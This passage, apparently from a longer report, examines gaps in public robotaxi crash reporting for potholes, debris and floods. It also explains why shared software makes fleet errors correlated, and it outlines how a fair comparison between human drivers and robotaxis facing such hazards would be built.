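The California DMV's *Collision Reporting Template* refers to the same federal definitions, so it offers no alternative. NHTSA streamlined its form in June 2025, but companies still write a narrative of each crash, and these narratives are probably the best place to look for mentions of potholes or floods.

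Companies can ask NHTSA to keep confidential parts of that narrative and whether the car was within its operating limits. The second detail matters especially for floods because developers routinely exclude flooded roads from those limits. Consumer Reports' *CR Comments to NHTSA on Crash Reporting for Automated Driving Systems* argues that the details of a crash on a public road should rarely be confidential.

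NHTSA analysts have come closest to a count. *Characterization of ADS Performance by Pre-Crash Movement and Crash Type* (Wiacek, 2026) sorted 1,493 crashes from July 2021 to June 2025. Of the 1,437 that involved light vehicles, 111 were forward impacts with a "stationary object/other". That group could include ladders, chains, gates and poles, which the analysis does not separate.

No public count of debris, water or pothole crashes appears to exist. One person could read 111 narratives in a few days and make a rough count of debris collisions, at least where the companies have not redacted the details. Teoh and colleagues read narratives by hand for their own study but call the method unsustainable as fleets grow. A checkbox for each hazard on the crash report form would remove most of the work.

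A count of crashes would still not give a crash rate, because companies do not have to report how many vehicles they run or how far those vehicles travel, according to NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting*. IIHS says that only Waymo voluntarily reports its driverless mileage, so outsiders cannot calculate how often other companies' cars crash.

Reporting rules also differ between people and robotaxis. A company must report even damage below $1,000 when its robotaxi was the only vehicle in the crash, so it might have to report a wheel bent in a pothole if the road surface counts as property. A person would just replace the wheel. Comparing the two sets of reports directly would make robotaxis look worse at potholes than they are.

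### Individual mistakes and shared ones

When one driver misjudges the depth of a flood, the next driver usually doesn't repeat the mistake. The next driver may have a taller car, and can turn back after seeing the first car stall. A second robotaxi with the same software is likely to repeat the first one's mistake unless it can also learn from the stalled car or receives a warning.

An average failure rate does not capture this difference. Suppose 100 vehicles approach a flooded underpass and each has a 2% chance of driving in. Two will do so on average, whoever or whatever is driving. The typical spread around that average (the standard deviation) is

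√(n × p × (1 − p) × [1 + (n − 1) × ρ])

where n is the number of vehicles, p is each one's chance of driving in, and ρ is the correlation between the mistakes of any two vehicles. If the mistakes are independent, ρ is 0 and the spread is 1.4 vehicles, so there will almost never be more than six in the water. If ρ is 0.1, the spread is 4.6. If ρ is 1, all 100 vehicles drive in at one flood in 50 and none at the other 49. Rescuers can probably cope with two stranded cars at every flood more easily than with 100 at once.

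Human drivers' mistakes are not fully independent either, because drivers follow one another. When a Waymo pulled into a coned-off area by a San Francisco freeway ramp in 2024, some of the vehicles that followed it had human drivers.

Shared software also lets a company correct a mistake in all its cars. Waymo restricted its whole fleet on the day it lost the car in San Antonio. No one can correct all human drivers this way, and the number who die in flooded vehicles has not fallen steadily since 2021, despite the slogan "turn around, don't drown".

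In the example, suppose all 100 of the fleet's cars drive into one flood and the company then fixes the fault for good. Human drivers, at two per flood, would reach the same total after 50 floods and keep adding to it. But the fleet keeps this advantage only if the fix works. Waymo's June software did not keep its cars out of closed freeway lanes, and an update can also introduce a new mistake across the fleet, as one did with school buses.

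IIHS's *Self-driving vehicles could struggle to eliminate most crashes* estimated that only about a third of human crashes result from mistakes that automated cars should avoid simply because they perceive more accurately and cannot become incapacitated. Avoiding the rest depends on how developers program the cars. A driver who sees floodwater and drives into it has enough information but makes a bad choice, and the car in San Antonio seems to have made a similar mistake.

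### What a fair comparison would count

A fair comparison would count how often human drivers and robotaxis encounter each hazard, instead of how many miles they drive. It would also record whether they pass safely, stop, suffer damage, get stuck or block other traffic. The encounters would have to be similar in speed, lighting, traffic and, for floods, water depth.

Robotaxis could collect much of the data on human drivers. A Waymo waiting at a flooded underpass can film the drivers who go through, turn back or stall. At a lane closure, it can record how many people drive between the cones. Fixed cameras would be less selective, because they would also record floods that the fleet avoided. They could be installed at many sites, since Texas alone has more than 3,000 low-water crossings, where roads meet streams, according to ProgramBusiness.

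A large difference between people and robotaxis could be detected from few encounters. If 2% of people and 20% of robotaxis drove into impassable water, about 50 independent encounters for each group would give roughly an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If the robotaxis' rate were 1% instead, the same chance would require about 2,300 encounters for each group. The robotaxi encounters would have to come from many separate floods to be independent.

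The comparison would also have to include cancelled trips. A fleet that stayed parked during every storm would have no flood incidents, but some of its usual passengers would drive themselves instead, and a few might drive into floodwater.
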